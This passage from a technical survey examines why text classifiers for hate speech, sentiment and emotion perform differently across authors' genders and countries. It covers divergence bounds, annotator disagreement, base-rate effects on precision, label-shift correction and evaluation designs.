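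Bamman and colleagues grouped over 14,000 American Twitter users by the words they used and found more evidence against a single male or female style. Many groups were mostly one gender, but some of these used language in ways that contradicted that gender's averages. A classifier trained on women from one such group may therefore do poorly on other women.

Classifiers that predict an author's country can also rely on topic instead of dialect. Dunn (2019), in *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification*, trained classifiers to recognise 14 national varieties of English from samples of 1,000 words, or about 59 tweets combined. Classifiers using single words achieved a perfect F1 of 1.00. Dunn thinks this is because of place names and local events, so a classifier could succeed by learning that people who mention Chicago are usually American. Classifiers using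 only grammatical patterns still scored 0.92 on tweets, but those trained on tweets scored about 0.40 on web pages, so the grammatical differences they learned were partly specific to Twitter. Similarly, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, found that classifiers that predict an author's gender or age learn some features that only work on one dataset, and make stereotyped errors linked to topic.

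### Words that change meaning

Some differences in meaning disappear once a model takes context into account. Huang and Paul (2019), in *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification*, cite earlier research in which women more often used "weakness" positively and men more often used it negatively. A word-count model trained on men will give the word a negative weight, and will apply that weight when a woman writes "Chocolate is my weakness". A fine-tuned model can use "chocolate" to recognise the positive meaning. The full sentence should get the same label whoever wrote it, so the concept shift in this example exists only when the text is reduced to word counts.

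The sentence "What a tramp!" doesn't show whether "tramp" is an insult or, as in New Zealand, a hike. A word-count model trained outside New Zealand adds its weight for "tramp" and flags the post. A fine-tuned model will probably rely on the meaning that was most common in its earlier training. To classify the sentence correctly in both cases, it would need the author's country or the rest of the conversation.

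Unlabelled posts can at least suggest which words to check. In a doctoral thesis, *Language, Place, and Social Media*, Wong (2026) trained separate word representations on Reddit communities for different countries. Each word's representation depends on the words that occur near it, so comparing representations can show that a word is used differently in New Zealand. The method also detected changes over time. For example, "snapper" shifted from a transport card back to a fish, and "chippy" from a potato chip to the nickname of a former prime minister. Ordinary text classifiers hadn't been effective at finding such variation. But these comparisons detect a change in p(x), specifically in which words occur together. They can't show whether readers would call a post abusive, and they would miss an insult that has become affectionate but still occurs among the same words.

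### A bound on test-group error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new group. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the training group and the test group. Leaving out an allowance for estimating the distance from a limited sample, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

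The term ε_S(h) is the error on new posts from the training group. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two groups write, counting only differences that this type of classifier can detect. Two classifiers of this type may disagree more often on one group's posts than on the other's, and half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair. If some pair disagrees on 4% of the training group's posts and 19% of the test group's, and no pair has a larger difference, then ½ · d(S, T) is 0.15. Computing the divergence requires posts from both groups but no labels.

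The last term, λ, is the total error on the two groups of the best joint classifier, the single classifier for which that total is lowest. If it gets 3% wrong on one group and 5% on the other, λ is 0.08. A classifier with 10% error on the training group would then have an error of at most 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.33, or 33%, on the test group.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier h*. On the test group, h makes at most as many errors as h*, plus one for each post on which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½ · d higher than on the training group. On the training group, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, with λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

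The bound reflects concept shift only through λ. Suppose every post contains the word from the earlier example, which is positive in 30% of men's uses and 80% of women's, and the classifier sees only that word. The two groups then look identical to the classifier, so d is zero. Calling the word positive gives errors of 70% for men and 20% for women, while calling it negative gives 30% and 80%. λ is the smaller sum, 0.90. A classifier trained on men calls the word negative and has an error of 30% on men, so the bound for women is 120%, which is no use because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Its actual error on women is 80%.

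Estimating λ requires labels from the test group, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need a classifier from another group. They assumed λ was negligible in their own experiments on product reviews because "good" and "bad" mean the same for books and kitchenware, but that assumption is much less safe for sarcasm or slurs.

The bound also does not predict the actual error. If two groups are identical and 20% of the labels in each cannot be predicted from the text, λ is 0.40 and the bound is 60%, but the error on each group would be 20%. The bound also applies to the error rate, not macro-F1, so when hate is rare, a classifier can have a low bound and still miss all of it.

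### The proxy A-distance

The exact divergence is usually too hard to compute, so researchers train a classifier to guess which group wrote a post. If e is its error rate on held-out posts, with equally many from each group, then

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

A group predictor that only guesses has an error of 50% and gives a distance of 0, while a perfect one gives 2. An error of 30% gives a distance of 2(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.8. The groups must be the same size, or the distance can be meaningless. If men wrote 90% of the posts, a predictor that always predicts "man" would have an error of 10% and give a distance of 1.6 without having learned anything.

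The distance also depends on how much text each example contains. Bamman and colleagues predicted gender with 88% accuracy, which would give a distance of 1.52 if there were equally many men and women, but they used all of each user's tweets, more than 600 on average. Predicting gender from a single tweet is harder, so the distance would be lower for the same people. Dunn's perfect result for national varieties corresponds to the maximum distance of 2, but much of it may come from place names that don't affect whether a post is hateful.

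A short distance doesn't guarantee a low error on its own either. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* describes classifiers that were trained on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested on biomedical abstracts. Condensing the features by combining them at random gave a distance of 0.223 and an error of 56.1%. Another method of condensing them, which used words common to both kinds of text to find features that behave alike, gave a similar distance of 0.211 but an error of 21.6%. The random method had made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart by discarding information needed for the task.

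For the same reason, putting the proxy into the bound doesn't give a guaranteed limit. The proxy tends to underestimate the divergence in the bound, because the search for the best group predictor is imperfect and the bound uses a more demanding comparison.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

Ben-David and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of other kinds of product and tested them on clothing reviews. Errors were higher when the training reviews were further from the clothing reviews by the proxy A-distance. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) also reports that most of the distance measures it tested correlated with performance on new kinds of text.

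*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison of 12 measures across three tasks and 130 combinations of training and test data. The table shows how strongly some of these measures correlated with the drop in performance on the sentiment task.

| Measure | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Rényi divergence (word frequencies) | 0.716 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (word frequencies) | 0.709 |
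| Proxy A-distance | 0.538 |
| CORAL (language-model representations) | 0.267 |
| Cosine (language-model representations) | −0.012 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.568 |

The correlation for vocabulary overlap is negative because overlap measures similarity, so more overlap went with a smaller drop. Simple comparisons of word frequencies did best for sentiment, while cosine, a popular measure, did not help predict the drop. A measure with a correlation of 0.716 accounts for about half of the variation in the drop. The ranking of the better measures is uncertain because the sentiment data covered only five kinds of review, which gives about 20 pairings. Kashyap and colleagues also assumed covariate shift and warn that other differences, such as in the mix of labels, could affect the results.

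Product categories are also an easier case than author groups, because people largely agree on what praise for a camera or a book looks like. Williams and colleagues found an encouraging correlation of 0.7 for abusive tweets, but it largely reflects differences between professions. Tweets aimed at people in different professions had fewer words in common than tweets aimed at men and women in the same profession.

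The distance between author groups can be a misleading guide to classifier errors. Huang and Paul could predict reviewers' gender well from Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants, so the proxy A-distance between men and women must be well above zero. Yet in Thelwall's experiments with TripAdvisor reviews of the same kinds of business, training on the other gender made little difference. The sites and reviewers differ, so this isn't a direct test. But men and women can describe hotels in recognisably different ways and still use the same words to say that a hotel was dirty.

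## How labels and base rates differ between groups

A classifier's score measures how well its output matches a set of labels, so the score can be lower for one group even if the classifier handles both groups' posts equally well. Annotators may have misread one group's posts, or people in the two countries may disagree about what is hateful. Even if every label is right, precision and F1 fall when the class being detected is rarer.

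### Annotators who misread authors

In enISEAR, annotators misjudged men's emotions somewhat more often than women's. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether annotators judge emotions better when the author is like them. The researchers collected 729 posts from 123 American social-media users, who labelled each of their own posts with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these.

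The similar annotators reached a macro-F1 of 0.32 and the dissimilar ones 0.28. This gap is small compared with the errors both groups made. It can't be attributed to gender, because the similar annotators matched the author on age, gender and race. A majority vote of five language models scored 0.40, and telling the models these three traits barely helped.

Wrong labels in the test data can create a gap between groups by themselves. Suppose there are two classes, the classifier is right about a share a of the posts, and annotators mislabel a share m of them at random. The measured accuracy is then

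a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m

If a classifier is correct on 90% of posts by each gender, but 5% of the test labels on women's posts and 15% of those on men's are wrong, its measured accuracy will be 86% for women and 78% for men. Wrong labels can also hide errors. If annotators misread men's training posts in the same way as the test posts, the classifier learns to repeat their mistakes, which count as correct when they match the test labels.

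### The same posts labelled in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares how people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts. The dataset, CREHate, takes 980 posts from an older, mostly American collection. The other 600 are Reddit and YouTube comments, which the team found with keywords suggested by people in the four countries other than the United States. Five annotators per country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

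The panels from all five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Any two panels agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. Each panel had only five people, so two panels would often disagree even if they came from the same country. When Lee and colleagues drew panels at random from all 25 annotators of a post, the panels agreed on about 81% of posts. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have occurred anyway. Nationality seems to add about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa.

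The team also examined 400 of the posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive topics. Some posts required local knowledge. British annotators considered a comment about "a pikey" hateful, but Australian annotators, who were less likely to know this slur for Travellers, didn't.

Lee and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether each post was hateful and scored its answers against each country's labels. The table also shows how well each country's annotators agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

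| Labels from | Annotators recruited through | Agreement | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mechanical Turk | 0.46 | 80.6% |
| United Kingdom | Prolific | 0.43 | 79.7% |
| Australia | Prolific | 0.41 | 78.0% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 0.35 | 78.0% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 0.34 | 74.7% |

The posts and the model are the same in every row, so the six-point gap comes entirely from the labels. Part of it may be noise, since accuracy was lower where annotators agreed less. But noise doesn't explain the whole gap, because on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95.3% of the American labels and only 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model is biased, but Singapore was the only country where they recruited through Tictag, and that platform's workers may have unusual habits. The older GPT-3.5 didn't show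 the same pattern, matching Singaporean labels slightly more often than American ones (71.9% against 70.6%).

GPT-4's accuracy on Singapore's labels was 73.3% when it was asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", a little lower than when the country wasn't named.

### Small differences between people, larger ones between groups

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, how offensive they found English social-media comments. At least three people in each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

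Agreement was low everywhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and people from different regions between 0.09 and 0.11. The gap was widest in Sub-Saharan Africa, where people agreed with each other 1.36 times as much as with outsiders. In the region of China and its neighbours, they agreed with both equally. The low figures partly reflect the choice of comments. Half came from a range where earlier annotators had tended to disagree, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned these topics. For instance, most people in North America and Latin America found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while most people in Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa did not.

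Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe gave this answer for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. People elsewhere may have been more inclined to guess, since Americans are unlikely to understand English comments less well than they do. If so, some of the regional differences in the ratings reflect differences in how often people guessed.

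*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed D3CODE and two similar datasets and found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Such small effects can still change a country's majority label. If 45% of people in one country and 55% in another consider a post hateful, two people from the same country will agree about it 50.5% of the time, and two from different countries 49.5%. Yet majority votes of 1,001 people from each country would almost certainly give the post opposite labels. With only five annotators per country, the majority would label the post hateful 41% of the time in the first country and 59% in the second, so a different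 panel could easily reverse either label.

The same reasoning explains Wang and colleagues' results from giving language models each annotator's demographics. For prompted models that also reasoned about how those demographics might matter, F1 on individual labels rose only from 0.410 to 0.426. When the researchers averaged the predictions over all annotators of a text, the correlation with the actual average rose from 0.43 to 0.54, because averaging cancels out individual quirks but keeps differences shared by a group.

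### Where the labelled tweets come from

The posts a classifier labels as hate speech depend on which countries' posts it was trained on. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. For the English, Arabic and Spanish tweets, they inferred the author's country from location tags and user profiles.

| Language | Tweets with a known country | Share of all posts in the datasets | Main countries | Underrepresented countries include |
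|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | 8% | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | 247,408 | 52% | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | 13,273 | 27% | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

The last column compares the datasets with all speakers of the language and with Facebook and Instagram users. Much of the English imbalance comes from Twitter's user base. Countries' shares of the English hate speech data had a 0.99 correlation with their shares of English-speaking Twitter users, although some large gaps remained. For Arabic the correlation was only 0.21, mainly because the largest dataset deliberately focused on Jordan. The English figures are the least certain, since Tonneau and colleagues could assign only one English post in twelve to a country.

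The annotators' country also matters. For about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets, the documentation shows where both the posts and the annotators came from, and the two at least partly match. The English datasets lack this documentation, so nobody can tell which country's labeling standard a classifier trained on them has learned.

### How strictness changes the base rate

People who understand a post the same way may still disagree about whether it counts as hate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses HateXplain, the American dataset used to build the detector that did badly on Nigerian tweets. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its training posts. Of the test posts they disagreed on, 42.6% had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels, which suggests that all the annotators of those posts saw an attack but some didn't think it severe enough to be hate.

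A stricter labelling standard raises the share of posts labelled hateful, even when the posts are the same. In the English test data of *Explain the Flag* (2026), 27% of posts were hateful under permissive labels, 50% under majority labels and 64% under strict ones. Two countries can therefore have different base rates because their users post different content or because their annotators apply different standards.

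### Why precision falls when the class is rare

Let π be the base rate, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. Among N posts, πN are hateful, and the classifier catches rπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N harmless posts. Precision is the hateful share of everything it flags, and N cancels out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

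The precision of a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate depends on how many of the posts are hateful. If 10% of 10,000 posts are hateful, it flags 800 posts correctly and 450 wrongly, so its precision is 64%. If only 1% are hateful, it flags 80 correctly and 495 wrongly, and its precision drops to about 14%. F1 for the hateful class falls from 0.71 to 0.24.

Real base rates can be lower still. In their study of Twitter's moderation, Tonneau and colleagues found 167 hateful tweets among 30,000 random ones from India, and 52 among 30,000 from the United States. The classifier in the example would have a precision of 8% on the Indian tweets and less than 3% on the American ones. To reach 50% precision on the American tweets with the same recall, it could flag only about one in 700 harmless tweets.

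Base rates don't explain every gap between countries in that study. Kenya had 59 hateful tweets and Nigeria had 51, both close to the American number, but the best detector's average precision was 0.10 in Kenya, 0.05 in Nigeria and 0.07 in the United States. With so few hateful tweets, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Chouldechova rearranged the precision formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts reoffending:

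f = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × r

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier can't have the same precision, recall and false-positive rate in both. For example, if the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, a classifier with 64% precision and 80% recall can keep both only if its false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.45%. A gap between groups on one of these measures therefore needn't mean that the classifier is worse at telling positives from negatives in one group.

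When base rates differ, setting a separate threshold for each group can only move the gap between them from one measure to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the evidence separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. At any shared threshold, the 50% group had more false positives and fewer misses. Lowering the 30% group's threshold to 0.30 gave both groups a false-positive rate of about 27%. By the precision formula, however, about 54% of the flags in the 30% group would then be correct, compared with 73% in the 50% group.

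### Correcting a threshold for a new base rate

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated for its training group, so that half of the posts with a score of 0.5 are hateful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is hateful are

odds = (how much likelier the text is in a hateful post than in a harmless one) × π / (1 − π)

If only the base rate has changed, the first factor is the same in the test group. The correct odds are then the classifier's odds multiplied by the test group's π / (1 − π) and divided by the training group's. A fall in the base rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the odds by (1/99) / (1/9), or 1/11. A post with a score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/11, so the probability that it is hateful is about 8%. Flagging only posts that are more likely hateful than not therefore requires raising the threshold from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92.

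If this correction lowers recall from 80% to 30% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.2%, precision rises from 14% to 60% and F1 from 0.24 to 0.40. But the classifier now misses 70% of hateful posts, which may be a worse result for a platform whose moderators check every flag anyway. The correction also can't improve average precision, because it multiplies every post's odds by the same number, which doesn't change how the posts are ranked.

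The new base rate is usually unknown, but Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate it from unlabelled posts. The classifier flags a share q = rπ + f(1 − π) of the test group's posts, so

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

The recall and false-positive rate come from labelled posts by the training group. If the example classifier flags 5.75% of the new posts, the estimated share of hateful posts is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. The method works even with a biased classifier, as long as it flags hateful and harmless posts at different rates. With three or more classes, the method uses a system of equations, which *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out in compact form.

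This only works if recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the new group, and a new dialect or topic can easily change them. If the classifier flags 10% of the new group's harmless posts instead of 5%, perhaps because it misclassifies a greeting as a slur, it will flag 10.7% of all posts. The formula then gives a base rate of 7.6%, although the true rate is still 1%. A correction based on that estimate would make the threshold far too low.

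*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares this assumption with the assumption that posts with the same classifier score are equally likely to be hateful in both groups. In the example, 64% of flagged posts and 2.3% of unflagged posts in the training group are hateful. If those shares hold in a test group where the classifier flags 5.75% of posts, the base rate there is 5.8%, not the 1% calculated under the first assumption. Both calculations use the same unlabelled posts, so those posts can't be used to determine which base rate is right. Wu and Resnick found that the choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

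They suggest asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A reviewer first has an opinion of a product and then finds words for it, so the words that go with each opinion may stay the same while the opinions become more or less common. Whether other people find the review helpful depends on the words already written, so it is more natural, though not guaranteed, to assume that the same text would get the same label while the mix of texts changes. By this reasoning, base-rate correction suits depression, which exists before the post, better than hatefulness as judged by readers.

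### Is a low score a failure or a disagreement?

A classifier that reproduced South Africa's CREHate labels perfectly would be 74% accurate when scored against Singapore's. The other 26% of its labels would be errors only if the classifier is supposed to follow Singapore's labels.

One argument for local labels is that local people know what the words mean. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom, so British annotators would mark ordinary Pakistani posts as hateful. In their survey of datasets, Tonneau and colleagues recommend annotators from the same place as the posts, and warn that applying one country's norms to another can lead to excessive moderation. Local labels also show whether a classifier suits the people its decisions affect. However, a few annotators can't represent a whole country. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation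 of their own three-person panels, and their annotators in Nigeria often disagreed with each other.

The case for one common rule is strongest when the people under attack are a minority. Most annotators in Australia and the United Kingdom thought a comment about Malays being "holier than thou" was hateful, while most in Singapore, where Malays are a minority, did not. The Singaporean annotators may have understood the comment better, or they may have shared the prejudice. If local opinion decides, a group can lose protection where hostility towards it is most accepted. A common rule also makes scores from different countries easier to compare. Davani and colleagues don't consider any culture's labels more correct, but they say that a group's greater readiness to find things offensive doesn't necessarily justify a separate moderation policy.

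Tonneau and colleagues combined the two approaches in their moderation study by recruiting annotators who knew the local context and having them all apply Twitter's written policy. The annotators used their local knowledge to interpret each tweet and the policy to determine whether it was forbidden. The labels still depended on individual judgement. Agreement on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral was about the same among American annotators as among Indian annotators, but agreement on whether hate was violent was 0.39 among the Americans and 0.61 among the Indians (Cohen's kappa). In all four countries, the labels for borderline cases also depended partly on the one author who checked the hate labels.

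Neither argument applies to emotion or depression. Whether an author was sad doesn't depend on a country's standards or a platform's policy, so annotators can be wrong about it. When a classifier scores badly on one group against outside annotators' labels, it may have labeled the posts more accurately than they did. Only information from the authors themselves can show whether it did.

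## How to test for the drop and find its cause

To measure a gap between author groups, researchers need to know which group each author belongs to. Few platforms publish their users' gender or country, so researchers usually have to infer both, and errors in these inferences tend to make real gaps look smaller.

### Assigning authors to groups

Some authors state their gender, as many TalkLife users do. These statements are probably at least as accurate as an outside guess, but a test that relies on them leaves out authors who don't state their gender, and those authors may write differently.

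First names work well for labelling authors' gender where the names are strongly gendered. In *DADIT*, Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) used a list of common Italian names to assign a gender to 1.3 million of 2.1 million Twitter users. Three members of the team checked 1,200 of these labels, and each judged more than 99% correct. The name list has to suit the country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's in Germany.

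Lupo and colleagues then hid the names and tested how well software could predict gender from other information. The table also includes the photo check by Huang and colleagues.

| Evidence used | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photo (Huang and colleagues) | Raters looking at the photo | 94.4% |
| Photo (Lupo and colleagues) | Gender from the name | 76.0% |
| Photo and profile text | Gender from the name | 83.1% |
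| Profile text and tweets | Gender from the name | 88.1% |
| All three | Gender from the name | 91.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would have been right for 64.4% of the Italian users. The two photo results differ partly because the teams used different software and partly because they measured different things. The raters saw the same photo as the software, so if it showed the user's daughter or favourite singer, both could agree and still be wrong about the user. Huang and colleagues also checked only 50 users per language, and accuracy ranged from 90% for Spanish to 98% for Italian and Polish.

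As the opening section explained, tweets are unsuitable for sorting authors into groups, however well they reveal gender. The evidence used to sort authors can even reverse a finding. When Huang and colleagues inferred race from photos, certain slurs were more typical of white authors, but an earlier study that inferred race from text had associated the same slurs with Black authors.

Software that predicts gender from text can also lose accuracy on new groups. The best text model in the Italian test, trained on Italian users, correctly classified only 82.0% of German users. Always guessing the more common gender would have been correct for about 78.9%.

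Some teams, including Aguirre and colleagues, keep only the users whose gender the software predicts with high confidence. In the Italian data, a confidence threshold of 80% raised F1 by about three points but excluded more than a tenth of users. A text-based method excludes the users who write least like others of their gender, so the remaining groups look more different than men and women really are.

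To label authors by country, researchers mostly use profile locations and geotags. A geotag records where someone posted from, which may be a holiday resort, and a profile location is whatever the user typed. Huang and colleagues accepted coordinates or a well-formatted place name and looked them up in Google Maps. Both they and Lupo and colleagues checked their gender labels, but neither team reports how often its locations were right. Coverage is also poor, at 43% of users for Lupo and colleagues and about a quarter in the Twitter moderation study.

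Huang and colleagues also reduced country to two groups per language. For English, these were the United States, with 60% of authors, and all other countries. A classifier that did well on British tweets and badly on Nigerian ones could appear to have no problem with the combined non-US group.

Both teams allowed only two genders, and the TalkLife analysis also compared only men and women, so these results can't show how classifiers perform on posts by non-binary people. Researchers can't identify non-binary people from names and photos, and software that offers only two options will mislabel them as men or women.

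Inferring gender, race or country also intrudes on privacy, because it attaches personal details to people who may have chosen not to give them, sometimes next to a label such as "hateful" or "depressed". Huang and colleagues published the inferred details but withheld user IDs, photos and coordinates, and replaced usernames and links in the tweets with generic symbols. This protection is incomplete, because people can often find a tweet's author by putting its wording into a search engine.

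### How assignment errors shrink a gap

Suppose half the authors are women and half are men, everyone posts equally often, and software assigns each author to the right group with probability a, regardless of what they write. The authors it labels as women are then a share a of women and 1 − a of men. If the classifier's accuracy is W on posts by women and M on posts by men, the measured scores are

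labelled women: aW + (1 − a)M

labelled men: aM + (1 − a)W

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (2a − 1) × (W − M)

With 88% accuracy, 2a − 1 is 0.76, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.6. At 76% accuracy it is measured as 5.2 points, and at 50% it disappears. Dividing the measured gap by 2a − 1 recovers the true gap but widens the margin of error. The formula is exact for gaps in accuracy but only approximate for gaps in F1.

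Errors in software that labels author gender shrink the measured gap between men and women more when the groups are unequal in size. If 90% of authors are men and the software labels 88% of each gender correctly, more than half of the authors it labels as women are men. A true gap of 10 points would then be measured as 4.3 points.

Errors in assigning authors to groups also put posts from the wrong group into the training data. If the groups are equal in size and assignment is 88% accurate, a "men-only" training set of 10,000 posts contains about 1,200 by women. Those posts could hide much of the transfer loss, since Williams and colleagues found that 125 tweets from a new group were enough to improve most of their classifiers.

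If errors in the gender labels aren't random, the measured gap can be too large instead of too small. Suppose a text-based method labels women who write bluntly as men, and a sentiment classifier does best on blunt posts. Mislabeling those women lowers the score for women and raises the score for men, which could create a measured gap where none exists.

### Choosing the training and test posts

In any design, the safest way to keep each author's posts in one portion of the data is to assign whole authors, rather than individual posts, to each portion. Huang and colleagues' random split is less of a problem for their English data, which average 1.3 tweets per user, than for the Polish data described earlier.

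**Random split with scores by group.** The simplest design is to train one classifier on everyone's posts and score it separately on each group. This is the right test for a platform checking its existing detector, but it can't measure transfer loss.

Equal scores across groups are reassuring only if the classifier works. A detector that never flags anything would seem perfectly fair, because in every group it misses all hateful posts and wrongly flags no harmless ones. One useful check is AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The BERT model that Huang and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.58 on English tweets and 0.47 on Polish ones.

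To build a **train/test matrix**, researchers train a separate classifier on each group and test each one on every group. *When Does Hate Transfer?* does this for 14 languages, which gives 196 scores. The matrix shows which groups transfer well to which others, and whether transfer works in both directions. It requires enough labelled posts from every group for both training and testing.

**Equal-size training sets.** A matrix can be misleading if some groups supply more training data than others. Classifiers trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the one trained on Persian, but they had about 9,000 training posts each and the Persian one had only 2,060. Cutting every training set to the size of the smallest would make the comparison fair. This discards data, so the test is worth repeating at several sizes where the groups have enough data. The training sets also need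 to have the same number of examples in the rare class, which the tweets aimed at male and female footballers did not.

Leave-one-group-out testing trains a classifier on all groups but one and tests it on the group left out. This imitates a launch in a country with no labelled posts, as in the held-out test that Koch and colleagues ran on GENDIS. Researchers also have to choose the threshold and training settings using only the other groups, or information about the new group leaks in. The test doesn't show which training groups helped. Leaving a group out also shrinks the training set, unless researchers add posts from the remaining groups to keep the total constant. With three countries there are only three results, which is little basis for predicting the result in a fourth.

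**Within-group against pooled training.** Researchers train one classifier on a group's own posts and another on the same posts plus everyone else's. If the additional posts help, the group was probably short of examples, and if they hurt, the classifier is probably fitting a compromise between groups. In Persian, for example, a classifier trained on the language's own 2,060 posts reached a macro-F1 of 80. The score fell to 67 with a balanced pool of 2,000 Persian posts and 26,000 in other languages. The datasets come from different teams, so the cause may be conflicting definitions of hate as well as conflicting uses of language.

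Researchers shouldn't choose training groups by their test scores and then report those scores as the result. *When Does Hate Transfer?* identifies clusters of languages that transfer well, then retrains on each cluster and tests the improvement on the same languages. The paper acknowledges that this confirms a pattern already visible in the data and doesn't predict results on new data. Choosing the groups using separate tuning posts would avoid this problem.

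### Splitting a drop into difficulty and transfer loss

Suppose researchers train equally large classifiers on groups A and B and get these macro-F1 scores (the numbers are invented).

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The classifier trained on A drops by 10 points when it moves to B. But a classifier trained on B reaches only 0.72 on B, so 8 of the 10 points are group difficulty:

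visible drop (0.80 − 0.70) = group difficulty (0.80 − 0.72) + transfer loss (0.72 − 0.70)

Replacing A's training posts with the same number of posts from B would therefore gain only 2 points. Unlike in the opening section's example of men and women, the test group here is harder to classify than the training group, so its difficulty adds to the drop.

The transfer loss is larger in the opposite direction, even though the score rises. The classifier trained on B improves from 0.72 to 0.75 when tested on A, but one trained on A scores 5 points higher there. Averaged over both directions, the visible drop and the transfer loss are both 3.5 points, because the difference in difficulty between the groups cancels out. A complete matrix can therefore give a fair average even if its individual drops are misleading.

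Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) proposed this decomposition in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* and applied it to more than 14,000 combinations of model, training data and test data. They compared kinds of text, such as book and airline reviews, rather than groups of authors. They found that a large visible drop often meant that the new texts were harder, and that in many cases only one of the two measures showed a loss. Larger training sets improved scores on both familiar and new kinds of text, but could slightly widen the gap between them. A growing drop therefore does not always mean that a classifier is getting worse at the new group.

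In the hate speech matrix, for example, the classifier trained on English scored 96 on English and 69 on German, while the one trained on German scored 90 on German. Of the 27-point drop, 6 points come from the German test set being harder and 21 are transfer loss. The two training sets were almost exactly the same size. Transfer from Urdu to Hindi seems to cause no loss, since classifiers trained on either language scored 85 on Hindi. But the Urdu training set was more than twice as large as the Hindi one, which could have made up for a real loss.

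Both parts of the drop, difficulty and transfer loss, have several possible causes. Difficulty can come from inconsistent labels, unclear posts or a low base rate. Transfer loss can come from unfamiliar words, words used with different meanings or a different labelling standard. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
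|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Add training posts from the group in steps | Its score keeps rising |
| Different topics | Compare the groups within each topic | The gap shrinks |
| Different language | Use only posts in a shared language | The gap shrinks |
| Different annotators | Have the same people label posts from both groups | The gap shrinks |
| Different base rates | Sample test posts so the class is equally common | The gap in F1 shrinks |
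| Different meanings | Show annotators the same text with different author details | They change their labels |

The drop can have several causes at once, and the results can depend on the order of the tests. If Kenyan posts differ from Indian ones in both language and topic, holding the language constant may also change the topics.

### How much of a gap could be chance

If a classifier has an accuracy of s on n independent test posts, the 95% margin of error is about

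1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

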